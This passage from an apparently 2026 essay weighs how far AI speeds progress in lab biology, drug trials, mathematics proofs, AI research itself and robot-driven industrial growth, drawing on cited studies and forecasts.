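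Nobody at Anthropic knows what ART does. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes its results as early, and other scientists have not yet reviewed them. The search that found ART took less than a day because the sequences were already in a database, but finding out what the system does requires experiments, which Anthropic's human scientists carry out by hand.

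Robots can take over some of that work. *A generalized platform for artificial intelligence-powered autonomous enzyme engineering* (Singh, Lane and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that connected AI models to an automated laboratory at the University of Illinois. In four weeks, the system completed four rounds of designing, making and testing enzymes. It made fewer than 500 variants of each enzyme, and one enzyme became 26 times as active at neutral pH. *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that GPT-5 ran more than 36,000 reactions over six rounds in a laboratory at the company Ginkgo Bioworks, and cut the cost of making one test protein by 40 per cent.

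These gains came from the methods that Kelly's critic recommended in 2013, which were to run more experiments in parallel and choose better between rounds. The problems also suited these methods, because an enzyme or a cell-free reaction gives a result within hours or days, so four rounds fit into a month. Four rounds of an experiment on ageing mice would take several years, even with the same robots.

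Advice from AI may help less when inexperienced people have to do the work themselves. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could give beginners skills that might be misused for biological weapons. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a laboratory with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. About four people (5.2 per cent) in the AI group completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with about five (6.6 per cent) in the other group.

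The trial had so few successes that it can't rule out a moderate effect in either direction. The AI group did better at growing cells, with 68.8 per cent succeeding compared with 55.3 per cent of the other group, though that difference could also be due to chance. The models date from mid-2025, and newer ones may help beginners more. Still, models that did very well on written biology tests gave these beginners no clear advantage in the lab.

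### AI-designed drugs in patients

Insilico Medicine's rentosertib is the clearest example of a drug that AI helped create from the beginning. Insilico used AI to identify the target, a protein called TNIK, and to help design the molecule that blocks it. The company says it went from target to first human trial in about 30 months, less than half the 5.5 years in the table above.

*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren et al., 2025) reports a trial of the drug in 71 patients with this disease, which scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more than at the start, while those on placebo had lost 20. This is encouraging because existing drugs mostly slow the decline. But each group had fewer than 20 patients, the trial's main purpose was to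 test safety, and some patients stopped treatment because of liver problems or diarrhoea. Only a larger and longer trial can show whether the benefit is real and lasts.

Figures for AI-designed drugs as a group are also promising but limited. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that 75 per cent of AI-enabled drugs at small companies passed Phase I in the latest three years, well above the rate for other drugs at similar companies. In Phase II they did about as well as the others, and too few have finished Phase III to judge how they do there. If 75 per cent of all drugs passed Phase I and the later rates in the table stayed the same, the share of drugs that win approval would rise from 6.7 to 10.6 per cent.

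The 75 per cent figure comes from a small number of drugs, and a high Phase I pass rate can mean either better drugs or more lenient companies. Chancellor notes that the whole industry passed more than 75 per cent of drugs through Phase I in 2006 to 2008. The rate has since fallen below 40 per cent, partly because companies now use Phase I to drop drugs that show little sign of working. The steady Phase II results count against leniency, since weak drugs that passed Phase I should have failed Phase II in larger numbers.

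Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* points out that no drug labelled as AI-discovered has reached the market. This is weak evidence about the drugs themselves, because trials take ten years and most of the drugs entered them too recently to have finished. The Phase II results are more informative. Most of the AI-enabled programmes in Roland's figures used AI to design a molecule for a target that biologists already knew. A better molecule is more likely to be safe and to reach its target, which helps in Phase I, but it can't cure the disease if the target is wrong, and researchers usually discover a wrong target in Phase II.

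## Research done on computers: mathematics and AI development

A proof needs no new observations, so mathematicians don't have to recruit patients or wait for cells to grow. A good enough reasoner could in principle find a proof by thinking alone. If a lack of intelligence limits progress in any field, it should limit progress in mathematics, and AI has recently improved at mathematics extremely fast.

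FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of it. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6 per cent by September 2026. In the meantime, Epoch had corrected errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems and reduced Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. If Tier 4 had errors at the same rate, those errors could explain less than half of the rise.

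Epoch's problems have known answers, so open problems test research ability better. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced results on ten open problems. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes the company's estimate that finding all ten results took roughly $2,000 worth of computation.

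A month later OpenAI claimed to have resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the model took 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it. Two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, allege that OpenAI used their data and ideas, which the company denies.

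On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, they cover 372 groups of related results, and the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. If each group answers one problem, the model produced something worth publishing for about one problem in eleven. The average result took about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, which anyone can buy.

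### Checking the proofs

Nobody yet knows how many of these results are correct. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported in late November that about 42 per cent of the main results had a proof that a computer could check. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but also expects some unchecked proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. The panel of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted before the release has not endorsed the findings.

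Human checking is much slower than the model's work. If a specialist needs two weeks to check one manuscript, checking all 722 would take about 30 years of expert time, while the model could have produced them in an afternoon by running on enough chips at once. Making the model ten times faster would hardly change when mathematicians could rely on the results. OpenAI had met the same difficulty in February, when it tried ten research-level problems from the First Proof challenge. Its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) noted that correctness was hard to establish without expert review.

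Formal proof can remove much of this work. The author writes the definitions, the theorem and every step of the argument in a precise language such as Lean, and a program checks that each step follows logically from the earlier ones. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how confusing it looks, so a reader who trusts the program doesn't have to follow the argument.

The drawback used to be the labour of writing such proofs. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof that the usual way of stacking oranges is the densest possible. Referees spent years on it and could only say they were 99 per cent certain it was correct. Hales then led a project to formalise the proof, and the project finished in 2014. If the 17-hour figure for Navier–Stokes is accurate, AI has made formalisation much faster. But formalisation still takes extra work, especially in fields whose basic definitions nobody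 has yet written in Lean.

Lean also can't check whether the formal theorem is the one the author meant to prove. For example, no one knows whether every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. But if someone's formal definition of "prime" accidentally included every odd number, the statement would be trivial to prove, and Lean would accept the proof. People therefore still have to check the statement and definitions, though these are usually much shorter than the proof.

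A formal proof also does not show that a result is new. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had only found existing solutions that the keeper of the problem list had missed. After the ten results of August 2026, Scientific American reported that experts spent days studying the nearly 250-page paper and found that two of the most exciting results used recent ideas without proper credit. These two were still advances, but smaller than OpenAI had suggested.

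Some of the October manuscripts are also very hard to read. In ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee describes a colleague who looked up one of his favourite problems and couldn't understand the solution. Proofs that people can't understand are a serious loss if the purpose of mathematics is human understanding. They would restrict a superintelligence much less, because it could build on theorems that no person understood. People who wanted to use its results would need only a formal proof and a statement they could check for themselves.

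AI's speed may also reduce what human mathematicians contribute. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, quotes the mathematician Terence Tao warning that even a rumour of someone's project can now set off a huge AI effort to finish it first. Tao fears that mathematicians will stop sharing promising research directions.

### Why AI research needs experiments

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI research is similar enough to mathematics that AI will soon be as good at improving itself as it is at proofs. *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, a November 2026 post on Noah Smith's blog Noahpinion, quotes his argument that both fields contain many easy gains for a persistent enough researcher. Both fields do have fast feedback, and their work takes place entirely on computers. But a proof can be checked without an experiment, while researchers have to train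 a model to find out whether a new way of training language models works.

These experiments use a lot of compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs only 10 per cent. A researcher can save compute by testing an idea on a small model first, but some improvements show up only at large scale. The paper also cites estimates that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 1.5 a year in small models and 2.5 a year in the largest ones.

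An AI laboratory could therefore be limited by its supply of chips, much as a biologist can be limited by too few incubators. A million brilliant AI researchers would produce far more ideas than the laboratory could test, and the researchers would themselves run on chips that could otherwise be used for experiments. OpenAI says that the share of its research compute going to AI programming assistants grew a hundredfold in six months.

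### Davidson's case against a compute limit

In a software intelligence explosion, AI improves AI software and progress accelerates without additional hardware. The most obvious thing that could stop it is therefore a shortage of compute for experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note by Tom Davidson, sets out this objection and argues against it.

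Let K be research compute and L the cognitive labour of researchers, human or artificial. Davidson gives the two equal weight, so the pace of software progress is

(½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where ρ does the same job as θ in Benjamin Jones's model. As in that model, a negative value means a ceiling. With K fixed, it is 2^(−1/ρ) times today's pace.

| ρ | Elasticity of substitution | Maximum pace, as a multiple of today's |
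|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 4 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 6 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 |
| −0.15 | 0.87 | 102 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | No limit |

Epoch AI used an elasticity of about 0.7, taken from American manufacturing, to argue that compute would quickly stop an intelligence explosion. Davidson reports that economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15. He thinks the value for AI research probably lies between −0.2 and 0.

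Some of Davidson's reasons concern the quality of the evidence. Economists typically estimate ρ from data in which the ratio of workers to equipment varies about twofold, while an intelligence explosion would change it many thousandfold. The data also reflect changes in the number of workers, not in how smart they are. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a laboratory were as good as its best one. Estimates over longer periods also tend to give a higher ρ, perhaps because firms need time to reorganise around whatever has become abundant, and fast-thinking AIs might reorganise a laboratory in days.

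Davidson also argues that we should count experiments rather than compute, because a laboratory whose algorithms become twice as efficient can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. A sceptic could answer that only experiments close to the size of the largest models matter, and a laboratory can't run more of those without more chips. He replies that the world's capacity for such experiments has fallen over the past ten years, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of chips, yet software progress did not slow down. This is good evidence against a strict limit, but laboratories were hiring rapidly at the same time, which could have hidden a milder one.

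Most of his confidence comes from his judgement that unlimited cognitive labour could design better experiments, stop failing ones early, optimise every piece of software and look for methods that need little compute. AI needs only one good route to improvement, so he thinks a maximum pace below ten times today's is implausible. But he has no measurement of this maximum. He relies on his own reasoning and on conversations with AI researchers, who have never worked with unlimited help.

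Davidson calculates that a shortage of compute would make little difference early on if ρ is between −0.2 and 0. With a thousand times as much cognitive labour, his formula gives a pace about 10 times today's at ρ = −0.2 and 32 times at ρ = 0. With 100,000 times as much, it gives 20 and 316 times. Even with a thousand times as much labour, then, the pace at ρ = −0.2 is about two thirds lower than at ρ = 0, although a tenfold acceleration would still be dramatic. Davidson puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10 to 40 per cent, defining it as a 100,000-fold increase in effective compute within a year on the same hardware.

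### Two answers from the same laboratories

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure the elasticity of substitution in AI research itself. They collected data on staff, wages, chip prices and training compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024.

In their model, the quality of algorithms, A, improves at a rate proportional to

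A^φ × F^λ

F is research effort, which combines compute and labour. If φ is below 1, proportional improvements get harder to find as algorithms get better, and if λ is below 1, researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. Once AI can replace human researchers, better algorithms let a laboratory run more AI researchers on the same chips, so labour grows with A.

Whether this feedback produces an explosion depends largely on the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour. If the two are substitutes, an explosion occurs whenever φ + λ is greater than 1, which earlier studies suggest is possible. If they are complements, the fixed supply of compute limits F, and an explosion requires φ to be greater than 1. In that case, a constant number of human researchers would also have produced an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

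The estimate of the elasticity of substitution between computation and staff comes from how laboratories responded to prices. In the first version of the calculation, laboratories buy raw computation. Computation became much cheaper relative to staff, and laboratories bought so much more of it per employee that the estimated elasticity was 2.58, which makes the two inputs strong substitutes.

In the second version, the laboratory buys near-frontier experiments, which are about as large as its biggest training runs. This version gave an estimated elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At an elasticity of zero, extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

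The answers differ because one uses the price of a unit of computation, which falls, and the other uses the price of a near-frontier experiment, which rises. If a unit of computation becomes ten times cheaper while the largest models come to need a hundred times as much of it, a near-frontier experiment becomes ten times as expensive. In both versions, laboratories spend a growing share of their money on compute. This suggests that compute is replacing other inputs if its price has fallen, but that other inputs cannot replace it if its price has risen.

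The second estimate has a serious weakness, which Whitfill and Wu acknowledge. They had no direct figures for research compute, so they relied on a single report about OpenAI and assumed that every laboratory used a third as much compute for research as for training each year. This assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, although that number is one of the two inputs they were studying. The 90 per cent figure for OpenAI implies nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training runs. A wrong ratio would not matter if the true one had stayed constant, but nobody outside the laboratories knows whether it did.

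The first estimate uses better data but leaves out the growing size of the models on which researchers test ideas. Both estimates use only 27 yearly observations. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive and propose an experiment in which laboratories would give teams random amounts of staff and compute and compare their progress.

### What the laboratories report

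AI laboratories already use AI for much of their own research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) says Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's software in May 2026. Yet in September the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the report that accompanies the model, found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress that Anthropic could attribute to AI. The table lists these and other figures from the company.

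| Measure at Anthropic | Figure |
|---|---|
| Merged code that Claude wrote, May 2026 | Over 80% |
| Lines of code merged per engineer per day, compared with 2024 | About 8 times |
| Speed-up of one piece of model-training code | About 52 times |
| How often Claude made better research decisions than people, April 2026 | 64% |
| Staff estimates of their own productivity with Claude Mythos Preview | About 4 times |
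| Staff estimates with the best internal model, October 2026 | About 12 times |
| Pace of overall progress, Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5 times |
| Pace of overall progress, Haiku 5.5 system card | About 1.7 times |
| Pace of overall progress, METR's estimate from internal data | About 1.9 times |

Almost all of these are Anthropic's own figures, and METR's depends on data that Anthropic supplied. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the twelvefold estimate very weak evidence because it came from quick, informal polls on Anthropic's messaging system. METR thinks the true acceleration could be from 1.3 to 3 times and guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of it. If that guess is right, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, so METR's result doesn't contradict the Opus 5.5 system card.

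The wide gap between 52 and 1.9 shouldn't be surprising, because under Amdahl's law the overall speed-up is 1.9 if about half of the work becomes twelve times as fast and the rest stays the same. At an AI laboratory, the rest could include waiting for experiments to run, for chips to become free, and for large models to finish weeks of training. People also have to review what the AI has done and decide what to try next, although the 64 per cent in the table suggests that deciding is becoming less of a bottleneck.

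The measures of code are also easy to misread. A model can write most of a program's lines while a person makes the few decisions that determine whether it works, and more code may be wordier or less useful. The 52-fold speed-up was on an automatically scored task, where an AI can try thousands of changes and keep whatever helps. Such gains can run out quickly. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of code that already runs at half of a chip's theoretical maximum speed, and so can become at most twice as fast. They also note that models beat people on many optimisation problems but still often fail at complicated debugging.

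METR saw no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this conclusion, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation. Outsiders can't check the conclusion, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts. He said explaining what drives the speed-up in Anthropic's research would help others go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up this research but said it was hard to say exactly how much.

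Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz thinks a simple extrapolation puts fully automated AI research less than a year away. But the latest rise, from 1.7 to 1.9, came from adding unreleased models to the data and is well within METR's margin of error.

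### Whether the feedback sustains itself

AI progress could double in pace without becoming an intelligence explosion, which would require each improvement in AI to speed up research by more than enough to offset the growing difficulty of the next. Cunningham and colleagues worked out how strong this feedback would have to be.

The Epoch Capabilities Index measures AI ability by combining scores from many tests. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7. On past trends, a one-point gain from better software requires algorithms to become about 15 per cent more efficient. Algorithmic efficiency has tripled each year while research effort has also roughly tripled, which suggests that a 15 per cent improvement in algorithms makes further progress about 15 per cent harder. AI progress would therefore accelerate without more staff or chips only if each extra point raised research productivity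 by more than 15 per cent.

To estimate the actual figure, they compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 16 points lower and had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain. Over 16 points, that is about 9 per cent a point, compounded, which is below the threshold. They expect the figure to rise as AI improves, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

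Small changes in these inputs can reverse the answer. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold each year, rather than threefold. In their formula, that lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent, so the feedback would already be strong enough. But they think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. A METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would mean only 2 to 4 per cent per point.

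Ramez Naam is more sceptical, estimating in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham's method gives a shortfall of roughly four to seven times when used with the lower productivity figures from METR's survey, so Naam's estimate is plausible if AI helps researchers much less than Anthropic's staff believe.

Naam's best evidence comes from OpenAI. On research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, its models succeeded without help only 86 per cent of the time. They succeeded 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes, whereas Claude Mythos Preview achieved that rate on three-hour tasks in METR's coding tests. Naam accepts that both the models and the tasks differ. But an AI that did research alone would have to complete long chains of such tasks. If each step succeeds 86 per cent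 of the time and nobody corrects the failures, a chain of ten steps succeeds only about 22 per cent of the time.

The laboratories' leaders sound much less doubtful. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that recursive self-improvement, or AI improving AI, "is starting to happen across the industry". In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI said that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, which does well-defined tasks under human direction, and that it aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. These claims contradict Naam less directly than they seem to, because he agrees that AI is helping to improve itself and expects it eventually to do so without people. He doubts that this would lead to runaway growth. Cunningham and colleagues point out that people use "recursive self-improvement" to mean AI helping to improve itself, AI improving itself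 without people, or runaway growth.

Even full automation of AI research might accelerate only some abilities. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates software improvements that let a laboratory run more AI researchers on the same chips from those that let AI do tasks only people could do before. Running more copies does little about the tasks that AI still can't do. Cunningham and colleagues similarly distinguish narrow abilities, such as optimising code, from broad ones, such as running a business. Narrow abilities could improve explosively, with each improvement helping to produce the next, while the need for data from the outside world held back broad ones. They acknowledge that a very good narrow system might discover how to learn from far less data, which would bring the broad abilities much sooner.

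Better AI can also reduce the shortage of compute by earning money. A laboratory with more capable AI can attract more customers and investors, buy more chips, and run more experiments. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in a fuller version of their model but expect it to be slower than the loop through software. The extra money can add compute only as fast as manufacturers can produce chips and builders can put up the data centres and power plants to run them.

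## Building machines, power plants and factories

A superintelligence might finish the drawings for a power station in an afternoon, but people or machines would still have to dig the foundations, pour the concrete, wind the generators and string the cables. Construction would go only as fast as the available welders, cranes or robots could work.

The stock of machines grows slowly because it takes machines to make more of them. A robot factory needs machine tools from other factories and steel from mills supplied by mines, all of which need machines of their own. Some of each year's output only replaces machines that have worn out. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) reports that factories installed just over 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, while the number in use rose by 9 per cent to 5 million. The net gain was about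 410,000, so nearly a third of the new robots replaced ones taken out of service.

### Growth rates of robots and AI

A thousandfold increase takes ten doublings, so a robot stock that doubles every year grows a thousandfold in ten years, and one that doubles every five years takes fifty. A stock that grows 9 per cent a year doubles every eight years and would take about eighty years to grow that much.

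AI grows much faster on most measures. The table combines the Federation's figures with prices from The Robot Report, a trade publication, and estimates for AI from Davidson and colleagues and from Davidson and Hadshar's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025).

| Quantity | Time to double at the recent rate |
|---|---|
| Industrial robots in use | 8 years |
| Industrial robots that a dollar buys | 21 years |
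| Nvidia's revenue from AI chips | 1 year |
| Computation per dollar on AI chips | 2 years |
| Efficiency of AI algorithms | 1 year or less |

The second row comes from the average revenue per robot, which fell from about $31,100 in 2018 to $25,600 in 2024. This measure ignores improvements in quality, but those seem to have slowed too. VoxEU's *Measuring robot quality* used Japanese data and found that the annual rate of improvement was about three percentage points lower in the 2010s than in the 2000s.

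AI chips are also made in factories, and their sales doubled in a year because customers wanted them badly. Industrial robots can do only a few kinds of job, so fewer companies want them. The 9 per cent is therefore better evidence of demand than of how fast manufacturers could build robots if they had to.

Forecasts of a robot boom have so far been too high. ARK Invest's *Industrial Robot Cost Declines Should Trigger Tipping Points in Demand* predicted that 3.4 million industrial robots would be sold in 2025 at under $11,000 each, but fewer than a fifth as many were sold. ARK assumed that costs would halve whenever cumulative production doubled. Todd (2025), in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, assumes a 20 per cent fall per doubling for humanoid robots, starting from $100,000 each and 10,000 made a year. Ten doublings would cut the price to about $10,700. But Todd notes that the rate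 ranges from 5 to 40 per cent in other industries. After ten doublings, the price would be about $60,000 at the lowest rate and $600 at the highest.

### Robots that build robots

Davidson and Hadshar describe how growth could become much faster once AI can do the thinking. In their first stage, AI directs human labour, for example by telling an inexperienced electrician which cable to connect next. They estimate that this might raise physical output about tenfold. Making average workers as good as the best would roughly double output, running firms better would roughly triple it, and the rest would come from people who had lost office jobs and moved into manual work.

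Tenfold seems too high. The best firms often have better equipment as well as better managers, and advice can't supply the equipment, as Davidson and Hadshar partly acknowledge. AI also gave novices no clear advantage in the laboratory trial described earlier, though that trial used models from mid-2025. Still, this stage could start quickly because the workers already exist.

In the second stage, robots do all the physical work, including making more robots. Davidson and Hadshar use American manufacturing to estimate how long the stock of factories and machines would take to double. In 2022, the sector added value equal to about half the value of its buildings and equipment. If all of that added value went into more factories and machines, the stock would double in about two years. They think very capable AI management could shorten this to a year or less, but their real-world estimate is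 "a few years, rather than months or decades".

Growth could then accelerate as robots became cheaper to make. If costs halved with every three doublings of the stock, as they have in the economy as a whole, the growth rate would double each time costs halved. A stock of robots that began with a one-year doubling time would grow a thousandfold in a little over five years, instead of the ten it would take at a constant rate.

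The third stage is nanotechnology, because small things copy themselves faster than large ones. Davidson and Hadshar note that fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, and suggest that machines might eventually match these rates. Some commenters thought even this was too slow for a superintelligence, and one of the authors agreed that evolution sets no upper limit on the speed. But besides copying itself, as a fruit fly does, a useful machine of this kind would have to make, directly or through other machines, everything else in a modern economy.

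Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, gets a similar answer from input-output tables, which record what each of 402 American industries buys from the others. He calculates that a fully automated economy that reinvested all its output would double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. Growth would be slower at first because the present economy has few robots and is short of the machine tools to make them. Overall production would take several years to double, while electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again.

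### Objections to a one-year doubling time

The one-year figures assume that nearly all output goes into further growth. In the discussion of *The Industrial Explosion*, one of its authors conceded that people consume about 80 per cent of output today, and that robot doublings would take five times as long if that continued. A one-year doubling time would then become five years, and thousandfold growth would take fifty years.

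Binder replies that reinvestment is low now because extra factories would have no workers. That is a good reason to expect reinvestment to rise once robots can run the factories. In his model, even an economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months. But how much an economy consumes is a choice that neither calculation can predict.

Energy could also slow the copying. A commenter on *The Industrial Explosion* cites a review that found a solar panel takes one to four years to produce as much energy as its manufacture used. A factory that relied entirely on its own panels couldn't copy itself faster than that. Another commenter answers that duckweed also runs on sunlight and doubles in days, so the limit applies to present panels, not to solar power in general. A new factory could also start with electricity from existing power stations. Binder expects an economy that gave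 up fossil fuels to take closer to two years than one to double.

Mines are harder to speed up. Another critic in the same discussion says a new mine typically takes more than ten years to get from exploration to a decision that it is feasible, 1.8 years for construction planning and environmental permits, and 2.6 years to build and start production. Binder notes that mining is only about 1 per cent of output, so even large cost increases would barely slow growth. This addresses the cost but not the delay. A manufacturer who can pay ten times as much for copper may still have to wait for the mine, unless higher prices bring in enough scrap or make a substitute worthwhile.

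### American aircraft production in the Second World War

Existing industry can switch to new products much faster than new industry can grow from nothing. The United States built about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and about 96,000 in 1944, doubling production every year on average. Carmakers stopped producing civilian cars in February 1942 and switched their factories to weapons. People managed this without a superintelligence because the government was willing to pay and industry already had machines and skilled workers.

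The same episode shows how long delays can be even when money is hardly a constraint. Ford began building its Willow Run bomber plant in the spring of 1941 and didn't reach one bomber an hour until 1944. National aircraft output rose by only 12 per cent between 1943 and 1944. By then the industry had taken on about two million workers, and the armed forces increasingly wanted bigger planes instead of more of them. Converting existing factories gives a large increase once, after which further growth depends on building new capacity.

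Todd expects a similar conversion, mostly of car factories, to allow production of a billion humanoid robots a year within five years. The car industry already handles enough material, since the world makes roughly 90 million vehicles a year at about 1.5 tonnes each, nearly twice the weight of a billion 70-kilogram robots. But a humanoid has dozens of motorised joints, and car factories don't make nearly enough precision gears and motors for a billion robots. To grow from 10,000 robots a year to a billion in five years, output would have to double every three and a half months, more than three times as fast as American aircraft production did in the war.

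### Chips, data centres and power

The construction of AI data centres is a more recent test of how fast industry can respond. The company xAI says it set up its Colossus data centre in Memphis, with 100,000 Nvidia chips, in 122 days in 2024. It saved time by using an empty appliance factory and by bringing in gas turbines, because the local grid couldn't supply enough power at first.

Chip factories take much longer to build. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, started building its first plant in Arizona in 2021 and began volume production there in late 2024. According to Davidson and colleagues, training a new AI model takes about three months. A factory can start making a new chip design within weeks, but would need about a year to produce as many chips as are already in use. A superintelligence that designed a much better chip could have the first samples fairly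 soon, but would wait longer for enough chips to make a difference.

A shortage of one component can hold up all the others. Since late 2025, demand from data centres has made memory chips scarce and much more expensive. Manufacturers responded by moving existing production lines to the fast memory that AI chips need, which takes about three times as much silicon as ordinary memory for the same capacity. This eased the shortage of fast memory but worsened the shortage of ordinary memory, and only new factories can relieve both. Better designs or software that needs less memory would help sooner, and a superintelligence could work on these.

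Some construction delays aren't physical. Of the fourteen or more years that a new mine takes, only the last 2.6 are mainly building work. Better analysis of rock samples might shorten the exploration, and a government could issue the permits in a day if it wanted to. Waiting lists can also have different causes. Buyers of large gas turbines wait because the factories that make them are busy, and AI couldn't cast the turbine blades. A data centre may wait for a grid connection because engineers haven't yet studied its application, and AI could do much of that study in hours.

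A pause on grid connections for data centres, such as the one in Texas in 2026, is a different kind of constraint because the people who imposed it can decide to end it. Ending it would speed up construction only where the grid had power to spare. Elsewhere, the data centres would still have to wait for new power stations.

### Whether robots lack only good control

Binder thinks that robot bodies are already adequate and lack only a mind to control them. If he is right, a lack of intelligence limits robots too. His best evidence is teleoperation, in which a person controls a machine from a distance. People have handled radioactive material this way since the late 1940s, and have since done underwater construction and surgery. None of those machines could have done the work alone. Binder also points to amputees who farm and weld with a split hook, which has two rigid fingers and no sense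 of touch.

A commenter on *The Industrial Explosion* makes the same argument about cars. Tesla has many cars on the road, and better AI would let them drive themselves without any new factory.

This evidence is sound but limited. Remote manipulators are usually much slower than a person working by hand, but it isn't clear how much of the delay comes from the machine and how much from controlling it through a screen and a joystick. Teleoperation also saves no labour, since a company still has to pay the operator, so its rarity isn't evidence that the machines are incapable.

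Robotics in 2026 partly supports Binder's view. Reuters' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* reports that many of the humanoids sold in 2025 did no productive work, because buyers wanted them for research or to generate AI training data. Those buyers evidently thought control was the unsolved part. Carmakers were running trials with at most a few dozen robots per company. Humanoids ran and boxed at China's robot games in August 2026, and Binder says current systems can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes, which is still far from building a factory.

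But better control wouldn't prevent every breakdown. IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype* explains that a factory whose robots work 99 per cent of the time loses about five hours a month, and that stopping a production line can cost tens of thousands of dollars a minute. Many customers therefore want 99.99 per cent, which would cut the lost time to about three minutes a month. The robot maker Agility has reached this in some specific jobs but not in general-purpose work. A smarter controller would prevent falls and dropped parts, and might detect a worn gear early, but somebody would still have to replace it.

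Cost is another difficulty. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot which works around the clock and replaces one worker at $30 an hour pays for itself in six weeks. The Robot Report quotes a leading developer who puts the cost at several hundred thousand dollars. At $300,000, the same robot would take 14 months to pay for itself, and more than two years if it worked at half human speed. A company that runs day and night could often do better by buying specialised machines instead. Binder reasonably expects mass production to lower the price, but the factories would have to be built first.

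Even if a superintelligence could control robots perfectly, it would have few to work with at first. The world has 5 million industrial robots, most of them arms fixed to a factory floor, and about 3.5 billion human workers. A superintelligence could make those arms far more useful as soon as it was connected to them, but it couldn't send them to a building site. If it wanted a power station in its first few years, it would probably have to rely on people to build one.

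## Why able people are often not used to their full potential

Many very able people never do the work they would be best at. Some economists argue from this that if the world gains little from its cleverest people, it might also gain little from a much cleverer machine. This follows only if extra ability makes little difference among humans, or if the things that hold able people back would also hold back an AI.

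### What extra ability is worth

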